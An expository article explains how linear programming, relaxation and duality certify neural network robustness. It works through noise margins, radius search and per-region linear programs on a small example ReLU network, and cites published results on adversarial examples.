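# Linear programming for certifying neural network robustness: smallest perturbations, linear relaxation and input bisection

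## Networks, perturbations and linear programs

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Small changes to the numbers can alter the class, and some are too faint for a person to see. Robustness certification means proving, for one trained network and one input, that no change below a stated size alters the class. The size of the smallest change that alters the class is the input's noise margin. Many certification methods compute the noise margin, or a safe underestimate of it, by linear programming, a technique for minimising a quantity under constraints. George Dantzig developed the technique in 1946 and 1947 for US Air Force planning problems.

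### The classifier

A feed-forward network computes its answer in layers. Write x for the input, a vector of d numbers. The first layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Each entry of the result belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's pre-activation. The neuron applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to its pre-activation and passes the outcome on to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with its own weights and biases. For layer k:

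z_k = W_k a_{k−1} + b_k,  a_k = σ(z_k),  with a_0 = x.

The last layer does not apply σ. Its outputs are the scores, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The weights and biases are learned in training, so they are known and fixed during certification.

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max{0, z}, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet in a kink at zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Everything else in the network is multiplication by constants and addition, so all the difficulty of analysing it comes from σ. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, collected 39 works on verifying robustness and noted that most work in the field considers plain layered networks of this kind, with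 ReLU, sigmoid or the closely related tanh.

The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. The correct class scores higher while the margin is positive, and the classifier's answer changes when the margin reaches zero. A classifier with ten classes has nine output margins at each input, and a verifier can check them one at a time.

A very small network will serve as an example throughout. It has a single input x and three ReLU neurons, with pre-activations x, x − 0.5 and x − 1. The correct class has the score 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), and its only rival has the score ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1). The output margin is therefore

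m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 3·ReLU(x − 1).

At the starting input, x = 0, all three neurons output zero and the margin is 0.6. At x = 0.8 the pre-activations are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, so the neurons output 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the margin is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.4.

### Adversarial examples

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is at most some small ε and the classifier gives them different classes. The standard example is a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after someone adds a little carefully chosen noise.

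The phenomenon is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. It drew wide attention when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep image classifiers have the same weakness. They posed the search for the smallest harmful change as an optimisation problem, solved it approximately, and found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise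 with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet half of them still got the right label, so harmful directions are rare and random testing will mostly miss them. Also in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, the date of a later posting), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, independently used gradients to find such inputs for several common types of classifier.

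Despite more than a decade of defences, networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision", according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). In the paper's experiments, one standard network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

They also point out that the usual test of robustness can only overstate it. The test runs a set of strong attacks and counts the images on which all of them fail, but a better attack may exist that nobody has thought of yet. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. It lists formal verification among the most promising responses. This method proves a property of the network's output mathematically, and NIST names the amount of computation it needs as its limitation.

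### Measuring a perturbation

Any such proof needs an exact statement of which changes it covers. Let δ be the perturbation, the vector of changes to the d input numbers. Three norms are in common use:

- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|, the largest single change;
- ‖δ‖₁ = |δ_1| + … + |δ_d|, the total change;
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance.

A radius ε then allows every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. For an image with two pixels, the allowed images form a region of the plane centred on the original. The ℓ∞ norm gives a square with sides of length 2ε, parallel to the axes. The ℓ1 norm gives a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance ε, and the ℓ2 norm gives a disc that contains the diamond and lies inside the square. On a real image, an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to ε at the same time, which can look like faint grain over the whole picture. An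 ℓ1 limit restricts the total change across all pixels, so the adversary can change one pixel conspicuously or many pixels slightly. An ℓ2 limit also permits either, but it allows a larger total change when the change is spread over more pixels.

Radii in different norms are not comparable. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, Salvatore and colleagues use the most common setting, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). A perturbation that moves every number by that amount has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

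*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason to prefer ℓ∞ for images. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, so they discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect. But small changes to many inputs can add up. Suppose a score is linear, w·x for some weight vector w. The ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε that raises the score most moves each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, which raises the score by ε‖w‖₁. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average.

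Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, which follows the signs of the gradient of the network's training loss. On a linear classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s, where this step is the worst possible one, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a nonlinear network the step only estimates the worst one, but at the same radius one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

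The ℓ∞ square and its counterpart in d dimensions have flat sides, so the 2d linear inequalities −ε ≤ δ_i ≤ ε describe the allowed set exactly. The ℓ1 diamond also has flat sides, but there are 2^d of them in d dimensions. Adding one helper variable t_i per input gives a shorter description, with the constraints −t_i ≤ δ_i ≤ t_i and t_1 + … + t_d ≤ ε. No finite list of linear inequalities describes the round ℓ2 ball exactly.

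### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest (or largest) value of a linear expression, the objective, over all points that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Points that satisfy the whole list are called feasible. Each inequality restricts them to one side of a straight line when there are two variables, or of a flat surface when there are more. The feasible points form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat sides.

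Take a classifier with two inputs and no activation functions, and let an adversary raise the inputs by u and v. Suppose the output margin is then 10 − 2u − 3v, and the adversary must respect

u + v ≤ 3,  u + 3v ≤ 6,  u ≥ 0,  v ≥ 0.

The points at which the margin has a given value form a straight line. As the value falls, this line slides across the feasible region and last touches it at a corner or along a whole edge, which has a corner at each end. Checking the four corners is therefore enough to tell whether the adversary can bring the margin down to zero.

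| Corner (u, v) | Output margin |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 |
| (3, 0) | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| (0, 2) | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 10 − 3 − 4.5 = 2.5 |

The minimum is 2.5, so the class does not change anywhere in the region.

Larger problems have too many corners to list. The ℓ∞ box around one CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 of them, a number with 925 digits. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, never to a worse one. It usually finishes quickly, but Klee and Minty constructed programs on which the number of steps grows exponentially. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm solves every linear program in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 made polynomial-time solution practical.

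The guarantee no longer holds if some of the variables must be whole numbers. If u and v in the example must be whole numbers, the best corner, (1.5, 1.5), is not allowed. Rounding it is unreliable because (2, 2) and (1, 2) break a constraint and (1, 1) gives a margin of 5, whereas the true minimum is now 3, at (2, 1). A problem that mixes whole-number variables with ordinary ones is a mixed-integer program. Such problems are NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them and most computer scientists expect that none exists. They remain NP-hard in general when the whole numbers are restricted to 0 and 1, which is the case that matters for networks because a ReLU is either off or on.

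### Proof by multipliers

The table of corners convinces only someone who trusts that it is complete. Linear programs offer a better kind of evidence. Multiply the constraint u + v ≤ 3 by 1.5, multiply u + 3v ≤ 6 by 0.5, and add the two:

2u + 3v ≤ 4.5 + 3 = 7.5.

The left side is the amount the adversary subtracts from 10, so every feasible point has a margin of at least 2.5. The proof does not use corners, and anyone can check it by arithmetic without knowing how the solver found the numbers 1.5 and 0.5 or whether its code has bugs.

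Other multipliers p and q also work. They must not be negative, since a negative multiplier would reverse an inequality, and the combined left side must be at least as large as the adversary's gains, which requires p + q ≥ 2 and p + 3q ≥ 3. Any such pair gives a lower bound of 10 − 3p − 6q on the margin. Finding the pair that gives the largest bound is itself a linear program, the dual of the original. No pair can give a bound above the true minimum (weak duality), and whenever the original has a minimum, the best pair's bound equals it (strong duality).

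Certification relies mainly on weak duality. The pair p = 3, q = 0 proves only that the margin is at least 1, below the best possible bound of 2.5. But any positive bound is enough to show that the margin cannot reach zero, so a verifier can stop before finding the best multipliers and still have a complete proof. When the variables must be whole numbers, even the best multipliers can leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum. With u and v whole, the minimum is 3, but no choice of p and q proves more than 2.5.

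### Relaxation

Relaxing a minimisation problem means enlarging its feasible set, usually to make the problem easier to solve. Every point that was feasible before is still feasible, so the new minimum is equal to or lower than the old one. In the example, dropping the whole-number requirement is a relaxation that lowers the minimum from 3 to 2.5. Replacing a network's activation functions with linear inequalities is also a relaxation.

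The direction of the error is what makes relaxation useful for proofs. If the margin stays positive over the enlarged set, it is positive over the original one too. Drop the constraint u + 3v ≤ 6, for instance, and the minimum falls to 1, at the point (0, 3). The classifier still passes. (This is the bound that the multipliers 3 and 0 gave, and for the same reason: a multiplier of zero ignores its constraint.)

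If we drop u + v ≤ 3 instead, the minimum falls to −2, at (6, 0). The negative value might reflect a real weakness of the classifier or only the points that the relaxation added. If the relaxed minimum lies at a point that satisfies the dropped constraint, which is easy to check, then it is also the minimum of the original problem. The point (6, 0) does not satisfy it, because 6 + 0 is more than 3, so we need to solve a tighter problem to determine whether the adversary can succeed.

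## The smallest perturbation that changes the output

Finding the noise margin is a minimisation problem. Let x₀ be the input, c its class, and s_j(x) the score of class j at x. The problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖  subject to  s_j(x₀ + δ) ≥ s_c(x₀ + δ) for at least one rival class j.

The linear programs above constrained the adversary and used the output margin as the objective. Here the objective is the size of the perturbation, and the constraint requires some output margin to fall to zero.

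A linear program cannot express the condition that "at least one" rival class catches up, because all its constraints must hold together. The remedy is to solve one linear program for each rival class and keep the smallest result. This must include rivals that are far behind at x₀, because they may gain faster. Suppose that one rival trails by 2 points and gains 1 point per unit of perturbation, while another trails by 5 points and gains 10. The first catches up at size 2 and the second at size 0.5, so the noise margin is 0.5.

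The constraint counts a tie as a change of answer. If the rival class had to score strictly higher, there might be no smallest perturbation, because the sizes of the perturbations that change the answer could approach a limit without reaching it. If no perturbation changes the class, as with a classifier that ignores its input, the noise margin is infinite.

Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, use the name "noise margin" for the size of this smallest perturbation when they describe verification by linear programming. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, describe it geometrically as the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the classifier's output changes. Other common names are minimum adversarial distortion and robustness radius.

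### The noise margin of the example network

The example network computes m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 3·ReLU(x − 1). As x grows, its neurons switch on at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and m is a straight line between these points.

| Range of x | Neurons switched on | m(x) | Course of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0.6 | constant |
| 0 to 0.5 | first | 0.6 − x | falls from 0.6 to 0.1 |
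| 0.5 to 1 | first and second | 0.6 − x + 2(x − 0.5) = x − 0.4 | rises from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| above 1 | all three | x − 0.4 − 3(x − 1) = 2.6 − 2x | falls from 0.6, reaching 0 at x = 1.3 |

Negative perturbations never change the answer, and positive ones first change it at 1.3, so the noise margin is 1.3. Because there is only one input, the margin is the same in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The network is a useful test case because its margin dips to 0.1 at x = 0.5 and rises on both sides. An attack that starts slightly to the right of 0 and moves in whichever direction lowers the margin will stop at 0.5 and miss the adversarial examples beyond 1.3.

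### Output margins, certified radii and attacks

The output margin at x₀ is easy to compute, but it does not measure robustness, because it is in units of score and the noise margin is in units of input. Multiplying every score of the example network by 100 raises the output margin at 0 from 0.6 to 60, while the answer still changes at 1.3. A large output margin can also go with a small noise margin. A network with the output margin 50 − 1000x has a margin of 50 at x = 0, but its answer changes at x = 0.05. The example network has a margin of only 0.6 at 0, yet the perturbation needed to change its answer is 26 times as large. The noise margin depends on how fast the output margin can shrink between x₀ and the boundary, which cannot be determined from the output margin at x₀ alone.

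A certified radius is a lower bound on the noise margin. If a method proves that the example network's answer is constant up to 0.4, the noise margin is at least 0.4, and the shortfall from the true margin of 1.3 is due to the method. *DualApp* (2022) calls the largest radius that a method can certify the "certified lower bound", and treats it as a measure of both the network's robustness and the method's precision. This makes networks hard to compare, because a low value can come from a less robust network or a less precise method. One way to obtain certified radii is to replace activation functions with linear inequalities.

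A successful attack gives an upper bound on the noise margin. If an attack finds that the example network changes its answer at x = 2, the noise margin is at most 2. A failed attack gives no bound, as the dip at 0.5 illustrates.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, describes CLEVER, a method by Weng and colleagues that estimates a lower bound on the noise margin from the fastest rate at which the network's scores can change. CLEVER approximates that rate statistically. If the estimated rate is too low, the resulting radius is too high and may exceed the true noise margin, so CLEVER's result is not a guaranteed lower or upper bound.

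### Tolerance to random noise

Despite its name, the noise margin concerns the worst perturbation of a given size. Franceschi and colleagues compared it with tolerance to random noise, which they defined as the smallest amount of noise that changes the class with at least a chosen probability.

For a linear classifier and the ℓ2 norm, they proved that the random tolerance is about √d times the noise margin, up to constant factors, where d is the number of inputs. An adversary moves straight towards the decision boundary, whereas a random direction in a space with many dimensions runs almost parallel to it. Typically, only about 1/√d of the random noise's length moves the input towards the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, and a classifier with an ℓ2 noise margin of 0.5 would usually withstand random noise of length 20 or more.

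The factor depends on the classifier and the norm. If a linear classifier uses only one of its inputs, random ℓ∞ noise is about as harmful as the worst case, because the other inputs do not affect its output. But if the weights point in a random direction, the factor stays near √d in every ℓp norm with p above 1. Franceschi and colleagues extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input, and their experiments on deep image classifiers matched the predictions.

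*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that worst-case robustness is too strong a requirement because real inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls, and that practical networks will rarely meet it. It proposes instead that a network be robust with at least a chosen probability. Such guarantees cover larger perturbations. For one small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, *PROVEN* (2018) reports a radius of 0.04394 at a confidence of 99.99% under random inputs, compared with 0.02722 from the worst-case method Fast-Lin.

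Suppose the noise in the example network is spread evenly between −r and r, and the answer must stay the same with a probability of 99%. The share of harmful noise is (r − 1.3)/(2r), which stays within 1% up to r ≈ 1.327. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduces the name "adversarial density" for this share. Measuring it makes sense when the noise comes from a sensor. But a radius of 1.327 includes harmful inputs, and an adversary can choose one every time, so only a worst-case guarantee protects against deliberate attacks.

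### Radius search

Many verifiers check whether the class is constant within radius ε instead of computing the noise margin directly. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε must receive the same class as x₀. Verifiers test this condition using the output margin. According to *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), it holds if the smallest difference between the correct score and any other score stays positive throughout the region. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, writes this as one minimisation of the output margin per rival class.

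Every perturbation allowed at radius 1 is also allowed at radius 2, so enlarging the radius can lower the smallest output margin but never raise it. The network is therefore robust at every radius below the noise margin and at no radius from there on. Radius search keeps an interval with a robust radius at its lower end and a non-robust radius at its upper end, tests the midpoint, and discards half of the interval.

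For the example network, the answer at radius 0 is yes because the margin there is 0.6. Asking first about radius 2 gives the upper end of the search interval.

| Radius asked | Smallest output margin within it | Constant? | Noise margin lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.4 | no | 0 and 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | yes | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | no | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | yes | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| 1.375 | −0.15 | no | 1.25 and 1.375 |
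| 1.3125 | −0.025 | no | 1.25 and 1.3125 |
| 1.28125 | 0.0375 | yes | 1.28125 and 1.3125 |

Six halvings have narrowed an interval of length 2 to about 0.03. Ten more would narrow it to about 0.00003. A verifier that returns an adversarial example with each "no" can speed this up. For example, if it returns the input 1.4 when it checks radius 1.5, the upper end of the interval moves to 1.4 instead of 1.5.

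The search must check whole regions rather than single points. If the constant in the example network is lowered from 0.6 to 0.4, the whole curve drops by 0.2. The margin then reaches zero at x = 0.4, is negative until 0.6, recovers to 0.4 at x = 1, and reaches zero again at 1.2. The noise margin is 0.4, where the curve first reaches zero. A search that tested only x = 1 would find the correct class there and wrongly continue to larger values. Checking the whole region of radius 1 would correctly show that it is not safe, because it includes points where the margin is negative.

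Each question may take a lot of computation to answer, and some methods will return "unknown". The search can still continue if "unknown" is treated like "no", but its lower end is then only a certified radius, and its upper end no longer bounds the noise margin. Radius search differs from input bisection, which keeps the radius fixed and cuts the region into pieces.

### A search with a model checker

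In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) ran a simpler search of this kind on a medical classifier. They used a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a system for one that violates a stated property. Their network distinguished two types of leukemia and had 6 input nodes, 20 hidden nodes and 2 output nodes. Its inputs were five genes chosen from the 7,129 genetic attributes in each sample. They trained it on 38 samples, and it correctly classified 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

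The noise was relative to the input, so a range of ±11% lets each value rise or fall by up to 11% of itself. Naseer and colleagues translated the network into the language of the model checker nuXmv and started with a large noise range. Whenever nuXmv found a noise pattern that changed a correct label, they reduced the range and ran it again. At ±11%, no such pattern existed for any test sample the network had classified correctly. Some samples were still classified correctly with noise of 50%, so the reported tolerance describes the most fragile samples tested.

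It also assumes that noise comes in whole percentages. There are 23 such values from −11% to 11%, which gives about 6.4 million combinations for five genes. These don't include a change of 4.5% in one gene and −7.2% in another, so the result doesn't show whether the network withstands it. Checking whole percentages would be enough if the output margin were linear over the whole range, because the smallest margin would then lie at a corner of the box, where every gene changes by exactly 11% in one direction or the other, and the grid includes the corners. But the margin of a ReLU network can dip between grid points. The example network with the lowered constant has a margin of 0.4 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so checking only whole numbers would give a tolerance of 1, although its noise margin is 0.4. For the same reason, ±11% is not a proven lower bound for continuous noise. The larger ranges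 that Naseer and colleagues had to reject are still valid upper bounds, because a failure on the grid is also a failure under continuous noise.

*FANNet* gives two versions of its definition of noise tolerance, one of which is the largest noise for which the output still equals the true label. Read literally, this gives almost 1.2 for the lowered example network, because the label is correct again just below that point. The definition matches the noise margin only if it also requires all smaller noise to be harmless. The tolerance is then the radius of the largest ball around the input in which the class stays constant. The search in *FANNet* meets this condition on its grid, because nuXmv examined the whole range of noise each time.

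### Noise margins across many inputs

A network's noise margin varies from input to input, so people usually compare networks by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that keep their correct class under every perturbation up to a fixed ε. An older proposal by Bastani and colleagues, described in the 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples*, used two numbers: how often an input has an adversarial example within ε, and the average distance to the nearest one in those cases. A network can do badly on the first and well on the second if most of its adversarial examples lie at distances close to ε.

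Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured the whole distribution of the critical ε, the largest ℓ∞ perturbation that provably leaves the class correct. They took 12 ReLU networks trained on MNIST and the first 100 training and first 100 test images. Leaving out the images that each network misclassified gave 2,301 pairs of network and image. For each pair, they searched for the critical ε on a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. If they could prove that the class stayed correct at 0.003 but not at 0.005, they recorded 0.003.

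They ran several questions at once, so that one answer could make another question unnecessary. A "yes" at one radius also answers the question for every smaller radius. A search on the training images took an average of 9,781 seconds with one question at a time, 6,717 with two and 4,433 with eight. However, running eight at once used more than twice as much total processor time as running two, because many of the questions turned out to be redundant.

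Which network had the higher robust accuracy depended on ε. At ε = 0.012, a common choice, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and another had 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first had 49% and the second 66%. An image's fragility also depended partly on the network. Between pairs of networks, the rank correlation of the noise margins for the same training images ranged from 0.18 to 0.82 and averaged 0.55. For test images, the average was 0.39.

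The shape of the distribution is less certain. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the margins follow a bell curve and a few inputs have much larger margins than the rest. If this holds generally, a sample of inputs would be enough to predict how many unseen inputs are fragile. But *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that approximate radii for 100 inputs per network were consistent with a normal distribution for 25 networks and not for 9. Passing either test is weak evidence, because it means only that about 100 values did not clearly contradict the proposed shape. Bosman and colleagues also examined adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately perturbed images, and most of these did not fit a log-normal distribution.

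Averages over a dataset can also hide differences between classes. In the leukemia network, samples of one type were more likely to change label under noise, and about 70% of the training samples belonged to the other type. Bosman, Münz and colleagues also found significant differences between classes in most cases for MNIST networks.

On the 12 standard MNIST networks, only 61 of the 2,301 searches left a radius unresolved between the largest "yes" and the smallest "no". Most searches on harder problems left such a gap. For the larger of two fully connected networks trained on traffic signs, 63% of the searches on test images had a gap after ordinary training and 85% after one form of adversarial training. In the second case, the largest "yes" and the smallest "no" were 0.029 apart on average, more than seven times the grid spacing. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same form of adversarial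 training, the verifier failed to settle any question for 62% of the test images within the available memory and a limit of one hour per question. Bosman and colleagues attribute the gaps to radii close to the noise margin, where the yes-or-no question is hardest to settle. As a search's interval shrinks, more of the radii it tests are close to this margin.

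## When linear programming finds the smallest perturbation exactly

A radius search narrows down the noise margin by testing one radius at a time. If the output margin is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), a single linear program can compute the noise margin directly. A ReLU network is affine on each of many separate regions, so a linear program can find the smallest harmful perturbation within any one of them, but the number of regions makes it difficult to find the smallest one overall.

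### Turning a norm into a linear objective

The ℓ∞ norm is a maximum of absolute values, so it is not linear in δ. One extra variable t gets round this:

minimise t  subject to  −t ≤ δ_i ≤ t for every input i,

plus a constraint that requires the answer to change. The inequalities force t to be at least as large as every |δ_i|, and at the minimum it equals the largest of them.

For ℓ1, the program minimises the sum of the helper variables introduced earlier, t_1 + … + t_d, subject to −t_i ≤ δ_i ≤ t_i. At the minimum, each t_i equals |δ_i|.

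This doesn't work for the ℓ2 norm. Minimising the norm gives the same δ as minimising its square, δ_1² + … + δ_d², which is not linear, so with linear constraints the problem becomes a quadratic program. Because the sum of squares is convex, polynomial-time algorithms exist for this problem too, but it needs a different solver.

### Linear classifiers

Suppose the output margin against one rival is m₀ at the starting input and m₀ + w·δ after a perturbation δ. The linear program for ℓ∞ is

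minimise t  subject to  −t ≤ δ_i ≤ t,  m₀ + w·δ ≤ 0.

Its answer has a closed form. The worst perturbation of size t moves every input by t against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by t‖w‖₁. The margin reaches zero when t‖w‖₁ = m₀, so the noise margin is

t = m₀ / ‖w‖₁.

With weights (3, −1) and an output margin of 0.8, the smallest perturbation has size 0.8/(3 + 1) = 0.2. It is δ = (−0.2, 0.2), which changes the margin by −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8. To prove that no smaller perturbation works, we multiply δ_1 ≥ −t by 3 and −δ_2 ≥ −t by 1, then add them to get 3δ_1 − δ_2 ≥ −4t. The answer changes only if the left side is −0.8 or less, so t must be at least 0.2.

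For ℓ1, the divisor is the largest absolute weight, because the adversary does best by changing only the input with that weight. For ℓ2, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

| Norm | Noise margin | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.8 / (3 + 1) = 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| ℓ2 | 0.8 / √10 ≈ 0.253 | (−0.24, 0.08) |
| ℓ1 | 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.267 | (−0.267, 0) |

With several rivals, each has its own m₀ and w, and the noise margin is the smallest of the resulting ratios.

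The closed form assumes that the inputs can take any value. Pixel values usually have to stay between 0 and 1, and a linear program can include these limits as extra inequalities. If the starting input in the example is (0.1, 0.5), the first input can fall by only 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.3. The second input must then rise to 1 to remove the remaining 0.5, so the noise margin increases from 0.2 to 0.5.

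### One linear program per linear region

If we fix whether each ReLU in a network is on or off, the network becomes an affine function of its input x. A ReLU that is on passes its pre-activation through unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero, so each layer only multiplies by constants and adds.

This function is correct only for inputs that produce the chosen pattern. Those inputs satisfy linear inequalities, which require each neuron's pre-activation to be at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off. The inequalities are linear in the deeper layers too, because fixing the pattern in the earlier layers makes the later pre-activations affine in x. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a polyhedron, one of the network's linear regions.

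On region r, write the output margin as w_r·x + b_r. The smallest harmful perturbation that ends in this region solves

minimise t  subject to  −t ≤ δ_i ≤ t,  the inequalities of region r at x₀ + δ,  w_r·(x₀ + δ) + b_r ≤ 0.

If the program is infeasible, the answer does not change anywhere in the region. The regions together cover all inputs, so the smallest result among them is exactly the noise margin.

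The example network has four regions, and its starting input is 0, so t is simply the distance from 0 to x.

| Region | Condition for a changed answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0.6 ≤ 0 | infeasible |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.6 − x ≤ 0, so x ≥ 0.6 | infeasible |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − 0.4 ≤ 0, so x ≤ 0.4 | infeasible |
| x ≥ 1 | 2.6 − 2x ≤ 0, so x ≥ 1.3 | t = 1.3 |

The dip at 0.5, where an attack can get stuck, is not a problem here because each linear program is solved separately over its own region. Neighbouring regions share a boundary point, where their formulas give the same value. Three neurons have eight possible on/off patterns, but only four occur here. For example, the first neuron can't be off while the third is on, because that would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 at once.

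### Searching only the region of the starting input

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, solved only one of these linear programs for each input. They ran the network on the starting input, noted which ReLUs were on, and searched for an adversarial example only among inputs that turn on the same ReLUs. They called this a convex restriction because it removes points from the feasible set, whereas a relaxation adds them.

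Restricting the feasible set cannot lower the minimum, so the estimate is never below the true noise margin, but it can be far above it. In the example network, x = 0 is on the boundary between two regions, and the linear programs for both regions are infeasible. The method would therefore find no adversarial example, although one exists at 1.3.

The estimate can also be finite but too large. In the version of the network with the constant lowered to 0.4, inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 and inputs of 1.2 or more get a different answer from x = 0.95. In the region from 0.5 to 1, which contains x = 0.95, the nearest adversarial example is at 0.6, a distance of 0.35. The nearest one overall is at 1.2, a distance of 0.25, but it lies in the next region.

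The estimate is exact if every perturbation up to that size stays inside the region. In the original network, a starting input of 1.2 gives an estimate of 0.1, and all inputs from 1.1 to 1.3 are in the region x ≥ 1, so no smaller perturbation was missed. Large networks usually fail this condition because they have so many neurons that some switch at much smaller perturbations.

Bastani and colleagues made a second simplification for speed by considering only the class with the second-highest score at the starting input. A smaller perturbation may be enough for a lower-ranked class to match the top class's score, so this simplification too can only raise the estimate.

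Even one program is large, because every ReLU contributes an inequality. Most of these inequalities don't affect the answer. In a small illustration with 8 hidden neurons, only two of the eight inequalities determined the region. Bastani and colleagues began with only the equations that describe the network, solved that program, and checked the solution against the inequalities they had left out. They added the ones it violated and solved again. They repeated this until a solution satisfied all the inequalities, which made it the best solution of the full program too. This cut the time per input from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds on LeNet, a convolutional network for MNIST digits.

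Bastani and colleagues summarised their results by adversarial frequency, the share of test images with an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ distance. On LeNet this distance was 20 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.078. The baseline was the approximate search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. Bastani's group also retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from each method.

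| Network | Frequency found by the baseline | Frequency found by linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the baseline's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Both methods can miss adversarial examples, so every figure in the table may be too low, and the higher one in each row is closer to the truth. Retraining on the baseline's adversarial examples reduced their frequency by a quarter when measured with the baseline, but by almost nothing when measured with the linear program, because the network had mostly learned to resist the baseline attack. The one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues was weaker than both methods and found only one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images.

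The linear program's solution lies exactly where two classes tie, so rounding it to whole pixel values often restores the original class. For retraining, Bastani and colleagues therefore required the other class's score to exceed the original's by 3.

On a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% test accuracy, the method took 10 to 15 seconds per image. It found adversarial examples within the same distance for 61.5% of the images, and their average distance was 2.82 pixel steps. One round of retraining lowered that share only to 59.6%.

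### Why one linear program is not enough

The feasible set of a linear program is convex, so it contains every point between any two of its members. The set of adversarial inputs may not be convex. In the lowered example network, the answer changes at 0.6 and at 1.2, but halfway between them, at 0.9, it is unchanged, with a margin of 0.3. No set of linear inequalities on x can include 0.6 and 1.2 but exclude 0.9. Adding variables for the neurons' outputs doesn't help, because the graph of a ReLU isn't convex either. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on it, but their midpoint, (0, 0.5), does not.

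Solving one program per region avoids this, but n neurons can create up to 2^n regions, one for each on/off pattern. With a single input, a hidden layer of n neurons has at most n + 1 regions, since each neuron switches at one point on the line. If each of n inputs feeds its own neuron, all 2^n patterns occur, which makes about 2 × 10^90 regions for 300 neurons.

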